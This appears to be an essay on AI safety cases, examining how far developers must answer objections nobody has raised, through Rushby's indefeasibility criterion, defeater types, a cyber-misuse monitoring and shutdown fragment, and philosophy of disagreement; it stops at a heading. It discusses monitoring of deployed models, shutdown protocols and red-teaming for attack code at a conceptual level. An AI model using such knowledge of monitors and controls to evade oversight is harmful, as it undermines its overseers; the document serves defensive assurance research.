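# How completely AI safety cases must anticipate objections that no one has yet raised

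## Safety cases and the objections made to them

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use and setting. The nuclear, aviation and railway industries have used safety cases for decades, and the companies that build the most capable AI models have begun to adopt them since about 2024. The quality of a safety case depends on how well it answers objections. Its writers can easily find the objections that reviewers have written down, but it is much less clear how far they must anticipate objections that nobody has raised.

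*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objectives state what "safe enough" means. In the paper's example, a risk is unacceptable if an AI system has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The arguments explain why the system meets the objectives, and the evidence (test results, expert consultations, trend forecasts) supports the arguments. The scope sets the conditions under which the safety case applies, such as who can use the model and which safeguards are in place. Buhl and colleagues presume that a system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe, so a gap in the argument counts against the developer.

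The developer normally writes the safety case before a major decision, such as whether to release a model. A reviewer, ideally an independent third party, then examines it. A board of directors or a regulator relies on the result to decide, and sometimes the regulator also does the review.

Many writers draw the argument as a tree, with the top-level claim at the root, sub-claims as branches and evidence at the leaves. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) mostly uses two kinds of argument step to connect the levels. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, for example by arguing that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk because none of the listed routes to cyber harm poses one. Substitution replaces a claim with one that someone can measure, for example by arguing that the model is bad at finding software vulnerabilities because it fails test tasks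 about finding them. Each step needs a side-claim to justify it, such as that the list of routes is complete or that the test tasks resemble real work.

A safety case is weakest where it relies on a side-claim that a list is complete. Goemans and colleagues, for example, claim to have identified every key reason why a test might understate a model's abilities, but they assume this without giving evidence. If anyone thinks of another key reason, the side-claim is false and the step that depends on it fails. Goemans and colleagues describe this kind of uncertainty as perhaps the core challenge for AI safety cases.

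### Why AI developers adopted them

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Other industries at the time mostly demonstrated safety by showing that a product followed design rules. Buhl and colleagues recount that a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s discredited that approach, because the rules did not lead developers to assess their systems' safety comprehensively.

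Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that car electronics and aircraft software have engineering standards that set how much assurance work each level of risk requires, while frontier AI has none. A frontier AI developer therefore has to explain in its own terms why its model is safe, and a safety case is a format for that explanation. It lets developers choose different methods as models change, and it gives outsiders explicit reasoning to criticize.

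The UK government's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research agenda in 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both included them in their safety policies. OpenAI came to them later. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced, alongside a safety review before a model advances from research to internal use or from internal use to release. Both papers are OpenAI's own accounts of its practice.

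It is disputable whether AI developers have adopted the safety case method or only its name. Feakins and colleagues argue that an established safety case covers a system from early design to decommissioning, whereas AI versions mostly justify a finished model by reporting that tests found nothing bad. They note that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout that process, and that testing is only one of many parts of the argument. If they are right, unraised objections matter more for AI than for engines, because a case based on finding no problems depends heavily on how good the search was. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work in any industry, although practitioners mostly believe that they do.

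### A fragment about undetected attacks

Goemans and colleagues' template for cyber misuse is an inability argument, which holds that an AI system is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm in question. For familiar kinds of attack, the developer can list the most likely routes to harm and test the model on them. Nobody can list novel attacks in advance, so Goemans and colleagues rely on detecting and responding to these through monitoring after release, a protocol for revising the safety case, and an emergency protocol for taking the model offline.

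Feakins and colleagues fault this part of the template because the claim that the system poses no risk of novel attacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. Barrett and colleagues had already sketched such an argument, using invented details. It has three sub-claims:

- Monitoring detects every novel attack within 1 day.
- The developer updates the safety case within 5 days of detection.
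- The developer takes the system offline within 1 day of the top-level safety claim becoming false.

A side-claim is that these activities follow one another without delay. Together the four premises entail that at most 1 + 5 + 1 = 7 days pass before the system is offline. A neighbouring branch of the argument concerns the damage possible in that time. Its premise is that no past novel attack cost more than $1 billion in the seven days after its detection, and its conclusion is that a novel AI-enabled attack would do no more than $1 billion of harm over seven days. Barrett and colleagues attach illustrative confidence figures to the steps and do not present the argument as strong.

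Barrett and colleagues raise a historical objection to the one-day monitoring claim: attackers without AI have launched novel attacks that stayed undetected for many weeks. Such an objection is a *defeater*, a claim that, if believed, would remove the justification for accepting a step or conclusion of the argument. They think this one is quite likely to survive investigation, because attackers work hard to stay hidden.

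They distinguish three kinds of defeater, all of which the monitoring claim can illustrate. A *rebutting* defeater gives reason to think that the claim is false. The history of long-hidden attacks is a rebutting defeater if one uses it to predict that these monitors will miss some such attacks, as earlier monitors did.

An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion, even if the evidence is accurate. Suppose the developer bases its monitoring claim on reports that corporate security teams share with one another, and every attack in the reports was detected within a day. Even if the reports are accurate, they contain only attacks that a victim noticed and chose to share, so the record would look the same if the monitors had missed a dozen others. Goemans and colleagues raise a related concern, that some attack methods stay undisclosed for national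 security reasons. They apply it to a different branch of the template, the choice of familiar attacks to test for, but it would also undercut the monitoring claim.

An *undermining* defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence itself. For example, if security teams habitually record discovery dates that are too early, their reports are unreliable and can't support any claim about speed.

The boundaries between these kinds of objection are not sharp. Barrett and colleagues treat the history of long-hidden attacks as an objection to the evidence for the monitoring claim, which is defensible because those attacks escaped other monitors under other arrangements. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) uses only two kinds, rebutting and undercutting, and counts inadequate evidence as undercutting. The finer division is still useful because different objections require different repairs.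 Better records resolve the complaint about false dates, but the complaint about unnoticed attacks calls for a different source of evidence or a weaker claim. If the one-day claim is false, the developer has to change the system or give up the argument. Barrett and colleagues suggest reducing the model's ability to cause novel attacks and then testing it again.

### Four ways for an objection to exist

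The history of long-hidden attacks is a *raised* objection because someone has stated it about this safety case. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, observe that all safety engineers question their own arguments but often leave the resulting defeaters implicit. If an engineer thinks of an objection and dismisses it without writing it down, reviewers can't check the reasoning. *Defeater Cards* (2026) therefore proposes a written record for each defeater, with the reasons for including it and, if the developer later dismisses it, the reasons for that too. It also warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters, which make an evaluation look more rigorous than it is. A long list of answered objections is weak evidence of safety if the developer picked the easy ones.

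All other objections are *unraised*, and they come in very different sorts.

A *foreseeable* objection is one that a competent search would have found with reasonable effort. The seven-day argument appears to contain one. Its timing claim includes the day spent on detection in the seven days, but its historical claim counts losses only from detection onward. If an attack did most of its damage before anyone noticed, the historical record would therefore omit most of the losses and be little help in estimating the total losses from the next such attack. Barrett and colleagues discuss two defeaters for the timing argument, and neither covers this mismatch. But their checklist for developers includes an item on using key terms consistently, and someone who used it to compare the two claims would probably have caught the problem. (Any objection given as an example has now been raised, so it can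 only show what was foreseeable before.) Reviewers can also check a new case for types of defeater that recur in published ones. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) classifies the defeaters identified in a review of publicly available cases.

An *unconceived* objection is one that nobody available to the search would have thought of. No one can give a current example, but it is easy to outline one. Suppose that two years after release, investigators discover an AI-enabled attack that leaves no trace that monitoring services collect and works by a mechanism no specialist had imagined at the time of approval. The objection "monitoring will miss attacks that work like this" was already sound and specific on the day of approval, but nobody could then have said what "like this" referred to.

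An *unspecified* objection is only the supposition that some sound objection to the monitoring claim exists. Barrett and colleagues come close to this in their checklist entry on "unknown unknowns", where they ask developers whether they have acknowledged that some risks remain inherently unpredictable. The example response is to state the limits of the evidence and plan for adaptive monitoring, which is awkward for this fragment because monitoring is itself in doubt. Barrett and colleagues see the difficulty. A developer who accepts a leftover doubt about monitoring is supposed to assess its risk, but nobody can convincingly assess the risk of an attack whose nature is unknown.

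Whether an objection is foreseeable or unconceived depends on who looks for it, so adding one person to a review can make an unconceived objection foreseeable without any change to the model or the argument. A developer's staff may have no way to learn of an attack method that intelligence agencies keep secret, while an official from a national cybersecurity authority may know it well. Goemans and colleagues recommend working with such authorities for roughly this reason.

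People who think safety cases should address only real objections tend to say that a developer need not answer "merely possible" ones. That phrase could mean any of the three sorts of unraised objection, so two people can argue about it for a long time while one means the mismatched seven days and the other means general human fallibility. If it means foreseeable objections, the developer is excused for not looking, and the dispute is about diligence and cost. If it means unconceived objections, the claim is close to a truism, since nobody can answer an objection that nobody can formulate, though one can still ask how hard the reviewers searched and how much margin the developer left for surprises. If it means unspecified objections, the dispute is philosophical, over whether the mere possibility of being wrong removes the justification for a belief. That possibility exists for every safety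 case, so if it were enough for rejection, no regulator could approve any.

### Attacking the model and attacking the argument

The term "red-teaming" causes a similar confusion because it can refer to two activities. *Model red-teaming* means trying to make an AI system behave harmfully or show a dangerous capability. *Case review* means trying to find faults in the safety argument. Buhl and colleagues list a report by external red-teamers as one item of evidence inside a safety case, which a case reviewer would then examine. Barrett and colleagues recommend "safety-case red-teamers" from outside the company, by which they mean case reviewers.

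The fragment shows how little red-teaming a model and reviewing its safety argument can overlap. A red team might spend months trying to get the model to write working attack code. Success would rebut a claim that the model is unable to do so, and failure would add some evidence for that claim, but neither would show whether the company would switch the model off within a day. Goemans and colleagues list the developer's strong incentive against a shutdown as a defeater. Barrett and colleagues add that pressure to keep the system online could make decision-makers ignore the emergency protocol, however well it performed in a drill, and they suggest that an independent authority oversee the decision. A reviewer can find this flaw without testing the model, by reading the argument and thinking about who would have to order the shutdown.

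So a developer can have an exhaustively red-teamed model and a barely examined safety case. Case review would reveal most objections of the kinds described above, but it needs a stopping point. Under Assurance 2.0, the method that Barrett and colleagues apply, review should continue until the case is *indefeasible*, meaning that its assessors have dealt with every reasonable objection and are confident that no remaining credible doubt could change the decision. A laxer reviewer might settle for answers to the objections that people happened to raise. Which objections, raised, foreseeable, unconceived or unspecified, must a developer answer before anyone may accept the case?

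## The standard that no objection be left out

The strictest answer is that a safety case must anticipate nearly all the objections that no one has yet raised. This standard originated in a philosophical dispute about what separates knowledge from a lucky guess. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, brought it into safety engineering, and his *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* (2020) defends it at length. An assurance case is a safety case generalized to other properties, such as security.

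### From a stopped clock to Tom Grabit

Philosophers since Plato have often defined knowledge as justified true belief. Bertrand Russell described a case that challenges this definition. Alice sees a clock that reads two o'clock and concludes that it is two o'clock. She is right, and looking at a clock is a normal way to justify her belief, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago, so it seems wrong to say that she knows the time. Edmund Gettier published two similar cases in 1963. Rushby describes their common pattern as bad luck that spoils the justification, followed by good luck that makes the belief true anyway.

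Many philosophers responded by placing stricter requirements on the justification. Russell's student Frank Ramsey proposed that it should come from a reliable process, which leaves open what makes a process reliable. Others, including Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson in 1969, required that the justification have no defeaters. "The clock has stopped" is a defeater for Alice, because if she believed it, she would no longer be justified in reading the time off the dial. It defeats her justification even if no one has mentioned it, so this criterion covered unraised objections from the start.

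A standard example, which Rushby takes from Lehrer and Paxson, shows that the criterion is too strict in this form. You see someone who looks just like Tom Grabit steal a book from the library, and you conclude that Tom stole it. Unknown to you, Tom's mother claims that he is away and that his identical twin is in the library. Her claim would destroy your justification if you heard it. But she has dementia, there is no twin, and Tom did steal the book. It would be odd if a false story that you never heard could stop you from knowing what you saw. Philosophers therefore changed the test to "no *undefeated* defeaters", which your belief passes because the mother's dementia defeats her claim.

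Under the amended test, an objection counts against a safety case only if there is no good reply to it. But a reply can face an objection of its own (the diagnosis of dementia might be mistaken), and so on, apparently without end. Rushby stops following the epistemologists at this point. He thinks many of their distinctions are irrelevant to engineers, who have no interest in badly justified beliefs that happen to be true. He does keep indefeasibility as a test of whether a belief in safety has enough justification.

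### What the parenthesis concedes

Rushby calls a safety case indefeasible if "there is no (or, more realistically, we cannot imagine any) new information" that could make its assessors stop believing it.

The words in the parenthesis make the test depend on what the assessors can imagine rather than on what information exists. If the test is that no such information exists, a safety case that missed the attack no specialist had imagined at the time of approval failed that day, though nobody could have known. With the parenthesis, the same case passed, because the assessors could imagine no such information. The parenthesis therefore excuses developers from answering objections that nobody has thought of. Rushby had little choice, because nobody can apply a test whose result depends on facts that nobody can find out.

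An awkward side effect of the concession is that an unimaginative team can pass its own case more easily than an imaginative one. Hiring an expert on covert attacks might make an indefeasible case defeasible because the expert can imagine more objections. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, partly avoid this by requiring assessors to be confident that no credible doubt could still change the decision. People who have barely looked for objections can truthfully report that they imagine no more, but that doesn't justify confidence that none exists.

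Rushby also limits the standard to *credible* objections, writing that an indefeasible case anticipates, refutes and records all those that its reviewers might raise. Without this limit no case would pass, because anyone can imagine information that would overturn a verdict of safety, such as a test next week in which the model writes working attack code. In practice, a developer must answer the raised and foreseeable objections except for those too far-fetched to be credible, and somebody has to decide which those are. But Rushby doesn't always keep to this modest reading, and in the same paper he praises the criterion for making developers argue that they have "thought of everything".

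### Confining doubt to the evidence

Rushby turns the criterion into a working method by setting different rules for an argument's reasoning steps, which derive a claim from smaller claims, and its evidential steps, which derive a claim from evidence such as test results.

Reasoning steps must be deductive, meaning that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be too. The seven-day argument for taking a model offline meets this requirement because it is simple addition. An argument that an airplane is safe because its wheels, rudder and wings are each safe does not, because safe parts can make an unsafe airplane. Many safety engineers accept steps in which the smaller claims only "strongly suggest" the larger one. Rushby rejects such steps because they leave room for a defeater that no one has noticed.

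Evidential steps cannot be deductive, since no set of test results entails that software is correct. Assessors weigh the evidence instead, and they accept the claim if the weight passes a threshold. Rushby suggests measuring the weight of evidence by comparing *p*, the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true, with *q*, the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. One such measure is

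$$\frac{p-q}{p+q}$$

The result is close to 1 when the evidence would be very unlikely if the claim were false, and it is 0 when the evidence is equally likely whether the claim is true or false. Rushby admits that credible probabilities are hard to obtain and that skilled judgment usually has to replace the calculation. Once a claim passes the threshold, the rest of the argument uses it as a premise, and all the uncertainty remains in the evidential steps.

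There can be too little evidence because tests cover only some of the possible inputs and human reviewers have limited hours. Rushby calls this a *graduated* defeater, and developers can manage it with more testing or another kind of evidence. Static analysis, for example, examines a program without running it, so it covers every possible execution, though only for a limited set of properties.

A *noetic* defeater is something wrong or missing that undermines the whole basis of the evidence. Rushby's examples are a faulty method of deciding whether a test was passed, and tests on components that differ from those in the actual system. More tests of the same kind would not fix either fault. His criterion requires developers to manage graduated defeaters but eliminate noetic ones.

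Testing an AI model on 200 hacking tasks when 2,000 were available would leave a graduated defeater, while testing a version that the developer later retrained would leave a noetic one. Some problems, such as bad prompting, are harder to classify. Bad prompts may make the model seem less capable than it is, which could count as too little effort (graduated) or as a flaw in the whole exercise (noetic). The classification matters because a developer who treats the problem as graduated may run more tests with the same bad prompts.

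### How a missing hazard becomes a question about hazard analysis

Engineers can count the components of a machine, so they can check that an argument covers them all. They have no definitive list of hazards to check against. Rushby has a procedure for this, which one can follow with the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk:

1. The developer adopts the general principle that a system is safe if its makers have eliminated or adequately mitigated all its hazards.
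2. Analysts search for hazards and produce a list, here the routes by which the model could help an attacker.
3. The developer argues that each hazard on the list is under control. Safety does not follow yet, because the list may have gaps.
4. The developer adds a side-claim that the list contains all the hazards. The conclusion now follows deductively.
5. The developer supports the side-claim with evidence about the hazard analysis, such as the method used, the diligence of the analysts and the method's past effectiveness.
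6. Assessors decide whether this evidence passes the threshold. If it does, they treat the side-claim as true.

The procedure turns the worry that there might be another hazard into a question about the quality of a piece of work. "This is not a trick", Rushby insists. A critic will answer that the doubt has only moved. The procedure does nothing to reduce the chance that the list of hazards has a gap, yet it leaves the argument looking watertight.

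Rushby defends his rules by arguing that engineers who allow merely suggestive steps never have to justify how close those steps are to conclusive. His rules require them to state as a claim that the list is complete and to give evidence for it. Goemans and colleagues, for example, assume that their list of reasons for misleading test results is complete, and under Rushby's rules that assumption would count as unsupported.

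His own measure of evidence, however, shows the limits of this defense. Suppose a diligent search that would catch nine in ten foreseeable hazards (an invented figure) finds no further hazard. This outcome is certain if the list of hazards is complete, and has a probability of 0.1 if the list lacks one foreseeable hazard. The weight of the evidence is then (1 − 0.1)/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.82, which is strong. Now suppose the missing hazard is one that nobody available to the search could have thought of. The search would end the same way whether or not the list was complete, so the weight is (1 − 1)/(1 + 1) = 0. A diligent search that finds nothing is therefore good evidence that the analysts haven't missed a foreseeable hazard, but no evidence about hazards they couldn't have thought of. For those, the developer has to rely on how often similar systems surprised their makers after this kind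 of analysis, and frontier AI has very little track record of this kind.

Aviation's long track record is less reassuring about hazards than about software. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, report that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify that a system met its safety requirements. They trace all modern aircraft failures to the earlier step of checking that the requirements deal with all the hazards, and they add that faulty hazard analysis may underlie some of these failures. In the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, nobody had dealt with the hazard of a single sensor failing. Rushby blames Boeing for apparently not applying the industry's guidelines with any diligence, which is a fair defense of the guidelines. Still, his procedure moves the doubt to the step of checking that all hazards are dealt with, where a very careful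 industry makes its worst mistakes.

A related objection from the philosophy of science concerns missing assumptions. The law that a metal bar lengthens in proportion to its temperature holds only if nothing rigid encases the bar, nobody is hammering one end flat, and so on indefinitely. Carl Hempel thought such open-ended conditions were a real problem for our understanding of scientific theories, though other philosophers disagreed. If he was right, it is doubtful that any reasoning step about a physical system can be strictly deductive. Rushby handles missing assumptions the same way as missing hazards, by having the developer claim that the stated assumptions are sufficient and give evidence for that claim. He grants that nobody can be sure of this in the abstract. But a developer who commits to a specific list gives reviewers something definite to challenge, which they don't get from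 the true but unhelpful statement that there may be other assumptions. This seems to be the best argument for Rushby's method, and it doesn't depend on the list being complete.

### Cost, padding and nuisance objections

Rushby considers several practical complaints, including that staff may spend a long time on potential defeaters that turn out to be harmless. He replies that if a case is indefeasible, its developers can dismiss further objections quickly because the reasons are already on record. That is plausible for a finished case, but developers do most of the work earlier, when they build the record.

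His standard also allows a smaller case for systems that pose less risk, but the case must be just as complete. He argues that their developers may collect less evidence but may not simply delete a subclaim, because the argument would at once become defeasible. The aviation software guideline DO-178C sets 71 objectives for the most critical software and 26 for its Level D, and Rushby treats these objectives as essentially items of evidence. Some defeaters no longer apply when the evidence they concern is left out. For instance, a developer who does no static analysis needn't show that the analysis tool is sound.

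Rushby answers the complaint that nobody can think of every unknown unknown with the procedure for hazards, and adds that the criterion is valuable because it is so demanding. An unattainable standard can improve people's work, but it is less suitable as a condition of approval, because assessors would have to either refuse every case or certify something they do not know.

Developers who fear leaving an objection unanswered may also pad the case with material "just in case", which makes the important parts harder to find. Rushby leaves this to good engineering management and says someone should screen each proposed defeater for relevance, effectiveness and parsimony. The advice is sensible, but it does not follow from the criterion, which provides no way to decide that a credible objection is too minor to include. A screening manager who works for the developer may also label unwelcome objections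 irrelevant.

The last complaint is that reviewers could keep raising imaginary defeaters endlessly. Rushby thinks indefeasibility helps to exclude such nuisance objections. A nearly complete case already contains the credible objections and their answers, so the developer can show that a proposed objection is already in the case, or that it fails for reasons already given. This works well against specific objections.

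The standard that no objection be left out works badly when an objection is unspecified. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes software that lets a reviewer attach a doubt to any part of an argument, in words as vague as "I think there is something wrong here". Until somebody resolves the doubt, the software treats the affected claim as unsupported, along with the claims above it, up to the top-level claim. A single vague doubt can therefore prevent the case from being closed and delay approval.

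Bloomfield and colleagues expect the developer to investigate each doubt and then either dismiss it as unwarranted or refine it into a specific defeater. This is useful during development, because doubts that are easy to raise help counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. In a final review, it can produce a stalemate. In one of their examples, the doubt is that a list has overlooked some cases, and they do not require a reviewer to say what is missing before the doubt takes effect. To refute it with a supporting argument, the developer would have to show that the list is complete, which is the point in dispute.

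### Doubts that may remain

In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby soften the standard by allowing some objections to remain. They acknowledge that every case leaves *residual doubts*, which are defeaters that the developer has not removed but has recorded, assessed as risks and knowingly accepted. A case with residual doubts can still be indefeasible if its assessors have examined each doubt and made a conscious decision about it. For example, engineers may design a system to survive the failure of only one sensor because experience indicates that this is enough, even though two could fail.

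In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby add a test for accepting a doubt. The developer must show that the likelihood of having misjudged it, combined with its worst possible consequences, falls below a threshold for concern. They sort the risks into four levels:

| Level | Meaning | May it remain? |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | One doubt exceeds the threshold on its own | No |
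| Minor | One doubt is below the threshold, but many might exceed it together | Only if manageable |
| Manageable | A group of minor doubts stays below the threshold in total | Yes |
| Negligible | Many trivial doubts of one kind stay below the threshold together | Yes |

Their example of a minor risk comes from static analysis, where people have to judge the questions about the code that the tool cannot settle. Ten such judgments might be acceptable, but a hundred might not be. Assessors then ignore the accepted doubts when deciding whether the argument is sound.

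These rules make the standard usable, but they were made for specific doubts. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby also write that a case loses its indefeasibility when there "may be doubts that we do not know about". Read literally, this disqualifies every safety case. A developer might try to get around it by recording "we may have missed a hazard" as a residual doubt, and Bloomfield and Rushby do list the fallibility of human review among the sources of residual doubt. But the developer would then have to combine the likelihood of a missed hazard with its worst possible consequences. If the worst consequence is thousands of deaths, the likelihood has to be tiny, and somebody has to show that it is. A developer will often find it easier to get approval for a known flaw than for the possibility of an unknown one.

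### A space of possibilities that someone can list

Rushby ends his paper by saying that assurance rests on systematically considering every possible contingency, which requires the space of possibilities to be "knowable and enumerable". He thinks commercial aircraft meet this condition at design time, because engineers can make conservative choices that keep the system predictable. The condition is harder to meet for self-driving cars, because machine learning can make the internal structure of their software opaque and because they operate in surroundings, such as a busy freeway, that their designers know only imperfectly. He hopes to preserve the method by gathering some of the evidence while the system is running.

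In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby go through the traditional process for critical systems in eight steps:

1. Describe the environment.
2. Set the system requirements.
3. Analyze the hazards.
4. Set the safety requirements.
5. Check that the safety requirements deal with the hazards.
6. Specify how the system is to work.
7. Implement the system and verify that it meets the safety requirements.
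8. Write the assurance case.

Machine learning makes steps 6 and 7 difficult because nobody has strong knowledge of how a learned system operates in a particular instance. Foundation models, the general-purpose models that other companies build into their products, also make steps 1 to 5 difficult because their developers typically don't know where customers will use them. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the developers of each application must carry out those five steps. For the foundation model's developer, the only step without a special difficulty is step 8, writing an assurance case that shows the first seven were sufficient.

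Work on frontier AI still uses the method. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) starts from an Assurance 2.0 case and adds claims and new classes of defeaters.

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) consider a thorough understanding of AI components infeasible at present, so they instead advise engineers to trust these components as little as possible and to surround them with simpler "guards" that check their behavior during operation. In a later position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they argue that shifting attention from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI" is the opposite of what is required.

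Guards could let part of the system meet Rushby's condition, since engineers may be able to list the ways a simple guard can fail even if they cannot do so for the model. But Bloomfield and Rushby point out that this strategy depends on well-defined safety requirements, because otherwise nobody can recognize when the system has entered an error state. The requirements may well omit a hazard that nobody has thought of, and the guard may then let it through. Their remaining strategy is resilience, or recovering after a failure, but they do not consider it directly applicable to existential or irreversible failures.

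## Arguments for counting objections no one has raised

Rushby's standard assumes that an objection can count against a safety case before anyone states it. Several philosophers have argued for something like this, mostly while writing about disagreement. Other writers have reached it by studying what scientists and engineers failed to foresee. Under some of these arguments, every safety case would fail, while others apply only to a careless developer.

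### A published case and a secret one

Suppose two developers build the same model and write the same safety case, which claims that monitoring detects every novel attack within a day. One developer publishes its case, and a security researcher replies that earlier attacks stayed hidden for weeks. The other keeps its case secret and receives no objections. If only raised objections count, the secret case is stronger than the published one, and any developer can strengthen its case by keeping it secret.

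The philosopher Thomas Kelly supplied the principle behind this example in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005). He observed that accidents often decide whether anyone actually disagrees with a view or merely could have, and that everybody would recognize these accidents as irrelevant to whether the view is true. Applied to a safety case, the argument is:

1. Whether anyone raises a given objection depends partly on accidents, such as who had time to read the case.
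2. These accidents have no bearing on whether the objection is sound.
3. Something that has no bearing on whether an objection is sound cannot change how much it counts against the case.
4. An objection therefore counts equally whether or not anyone has raised it.

Kelly used the principle to play down actual disagreement. He reasoned that if merely possible disagreement need not worry us, actual disagreement need not either, and people should judge the arguments on their merits. Catherine Elgin's *Persistent disagreement* (2010) considers the reverse inference. It is a matter of chance whether you have an epistemic peer, someone as well informed as you and as good at judging the evidence, so perhaps the opinions of possible peers matter too. The same premise therefore supports deferring to imaginary reviewers as well as it supports ignoring real ones.

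Kelly later changed his mind about part of this. In 2005 he doubted that another person's opinion tells you much about a question once you have all the evidence that person relied on, but in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2010) he holds that it usually tells you something. He imagines a mathematician who finds a valid proof and shows it separately to her colleagues, who all judge it unsound. She should still become less confident, because she cannot be certain that the mistake is theirs. Their verdicts are *higher-order evidence*, meaning evidence about how well she has handled her original evidence.

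Kelly's later view is the best reply to the contingency argument, because it shows that step 3 is false. When the security researcher objects, the developer learns both what the objection is and that a competent reader of the case believes it. That the reader believes it is extra evidence that the developer misjudged something, and the secret developer doesn't have this evidence. It may be an accident that the researcher objected, but all evidence depends on accidents like this. A thermometer reading is evidence about the temperature even if someone looked at it by accident.

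The argument does succeed for the content of an objection. The history of long-hidden attacks is equally relevant to both monitoring claims, and a developer who keeps its case secret but knows that history cannot ignore it just because no one has written in to object. On Kelly's later view, the secret case also lacks support that the published case can gain. If competent outsiders study the published case and find no fault, their verdict is evidence in its favor, though how much depends on how likely they were to find one.

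### Critics nobody asked

Ballantyne (2014), in *Counterfactual Philosophers*, argues that people should sometimes give up a philosophical belief after reflecting on philosophers who could have been working today but aren't. Some of these missing philosophers died young, and others chose different careers. Pigliucci (2012), in *Is there a problem of counterfactual philosophers?*, reports the argument from a talk that Ballantyne gave. It has a natural counterpart for safety cases:

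1. Many capable people who share the assessors' general methods could have reviewed this case but did not, perhaps because they lacked security clearance or work in another field.
2. If they had reviewed it, they would very likely have found a defeater.
3. Anyone with good reason to believe this has reason to doubt the case now.

The second premise is the doubtful one. It is most plausible when the actual reviewers resemble one another. Kelly discusses the philosopher G. A. Cohen's observation that philosophers of his generation who trained at Oxford almost all accepted the distinction between analytic truths, which are true by virtue of meaning, and synthetic ones, while those who trained at Harvard mostly rejected it. Cohen couldn't believe that each group had reached its view independently. Kelly concludes that the number of people who share an opinion means little if they got it from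 the same teachers. If most reviewers of AI safety cases learned the subject at the same few companies, their agreement is similarly weak evidence, and someone trained elsewhere might well object.

In his talk, Ballantyne considered the objection that the missing critics cancel out, since some would find faults and others would find answers to them. He takes up a related point in his book *Knowing Our Limits* (2019). According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he holds that the mere possibility of a reply does not defeat a hypothetical objection, because we would still be uncertain which was correct. This answer has more force for safety cases than for philosophy. If reviewers presume that a system is unsafe until someone shows otherwise, as Buhl and colleagues do, uncertainty counts against the developer.

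Pigliucci asked Ballantyne "so what?" at the talk. He thinks philosophers can only go on answering the objections that real people make, because the missing philosophers do not exist and nobody has access to their arguments. This is a good reply within philosophy, where nobody can get objections from someone who died young. It is much weaker for a developer, who can often hire the missing critic. If a company has never asked anyone with experience of covert attacks to read its monitoring claim, it can't dismiss the objections they might raise on the grounds that such critics don't exist.

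A reader of Pigliucci's blog asked why the argument needs imaginary people when one could just ask whether a counterargument exists. The best answer is that some missing critics are much better evidence than others. *Conciliationism and Merely Possible Disagreement* (Barnett and Li, 2016) illustrates the difference with two cases. In the first, a tyrant who can foresee people's beliefs executes the 1,000 people who would have come to believe a certain claim. The 1,000 survivors, who know what he did, all reject the claim, but their agreement should not reassure them. In the second, you merely realize that a peer could have disagreed with you. That is true of almost any belief, so if it were a reason to suspend judgment, you would have to suspend judgment about almost everything.

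Barnett and Li treat other people's opinions as a sample. For reviewers of a safety case, their test is that a good way of selecting reviewers satisfies

$$P(\text{objects} \mid \text{selected}) \approx P(\text{objects})$$

Learning that the procedure picked a certain reviewer should tell you almost nothing about whether that reviewer objects. If you imagine a peer who disagrees, you have picked the peer for disagreeing, so the probability that they object, given that you picked them, is 1, and their imagined opinion gives you no evidence. The survivors' opinions are also a biased sample, because the tyrant killed everyone on the other side. The sample becomes fair only if the survivors include what the dead would have believed.

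A developer can do something similar without harming anyone. Suppose it describes its safety case to twenty specialists and gives full access only to the ten who sound favorable, all of whom approve. The other ten have raised no objection because they were not given full access. An assessor who knows how the developer chose its reviewers should assume that the excluded ten would probably object. By contrast, a critic who says only that some expert somewhere would disagree gives the assessor no reason to change anything.

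Conciliationists hold that you should move toward a peer's opinion when you discover a disagreement. Barnett and Li report that most conciliationists who have discussed merely possible disagreement, including Brandon Carey, give it little or no weight. This is understandable, because actual disagreement between two reliable people is evidence that one of them has made a mistake, while the mere possibility of disagreement is not. In a 2013 paper with Jonathan Matheson, Carey allowed an exception for "nearby" disagreement, where the consensus would have been different in many situations only slightly unlike our own. Barnett and Li prefer their statistical test because it avoids disputes about which possible situations are near.

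Their test also rules out some actual dissent. Suppose you take a math exam with a million people who each get 90% of such questions right, and the teacher lists 100 who disagree with your answer to question 17. Even if you are right, about 100,000 people will have got it wrong, so the teacher could easily find 100.

An objection to a safety case has content that other people can check, whereas the people on the teacher's list supply only answers, which can only be counted. If one reviewer in a million finds that the seven-day argument leaves out damage done before detection, the argument has that fault, no matter how hard the reviewer was looking for one. Assessors can therefore use the selection test to decide how to weigh reviewers' verdicts, but it gives them no reason to dismiss a specific fault.

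### Evidence that somebody else has

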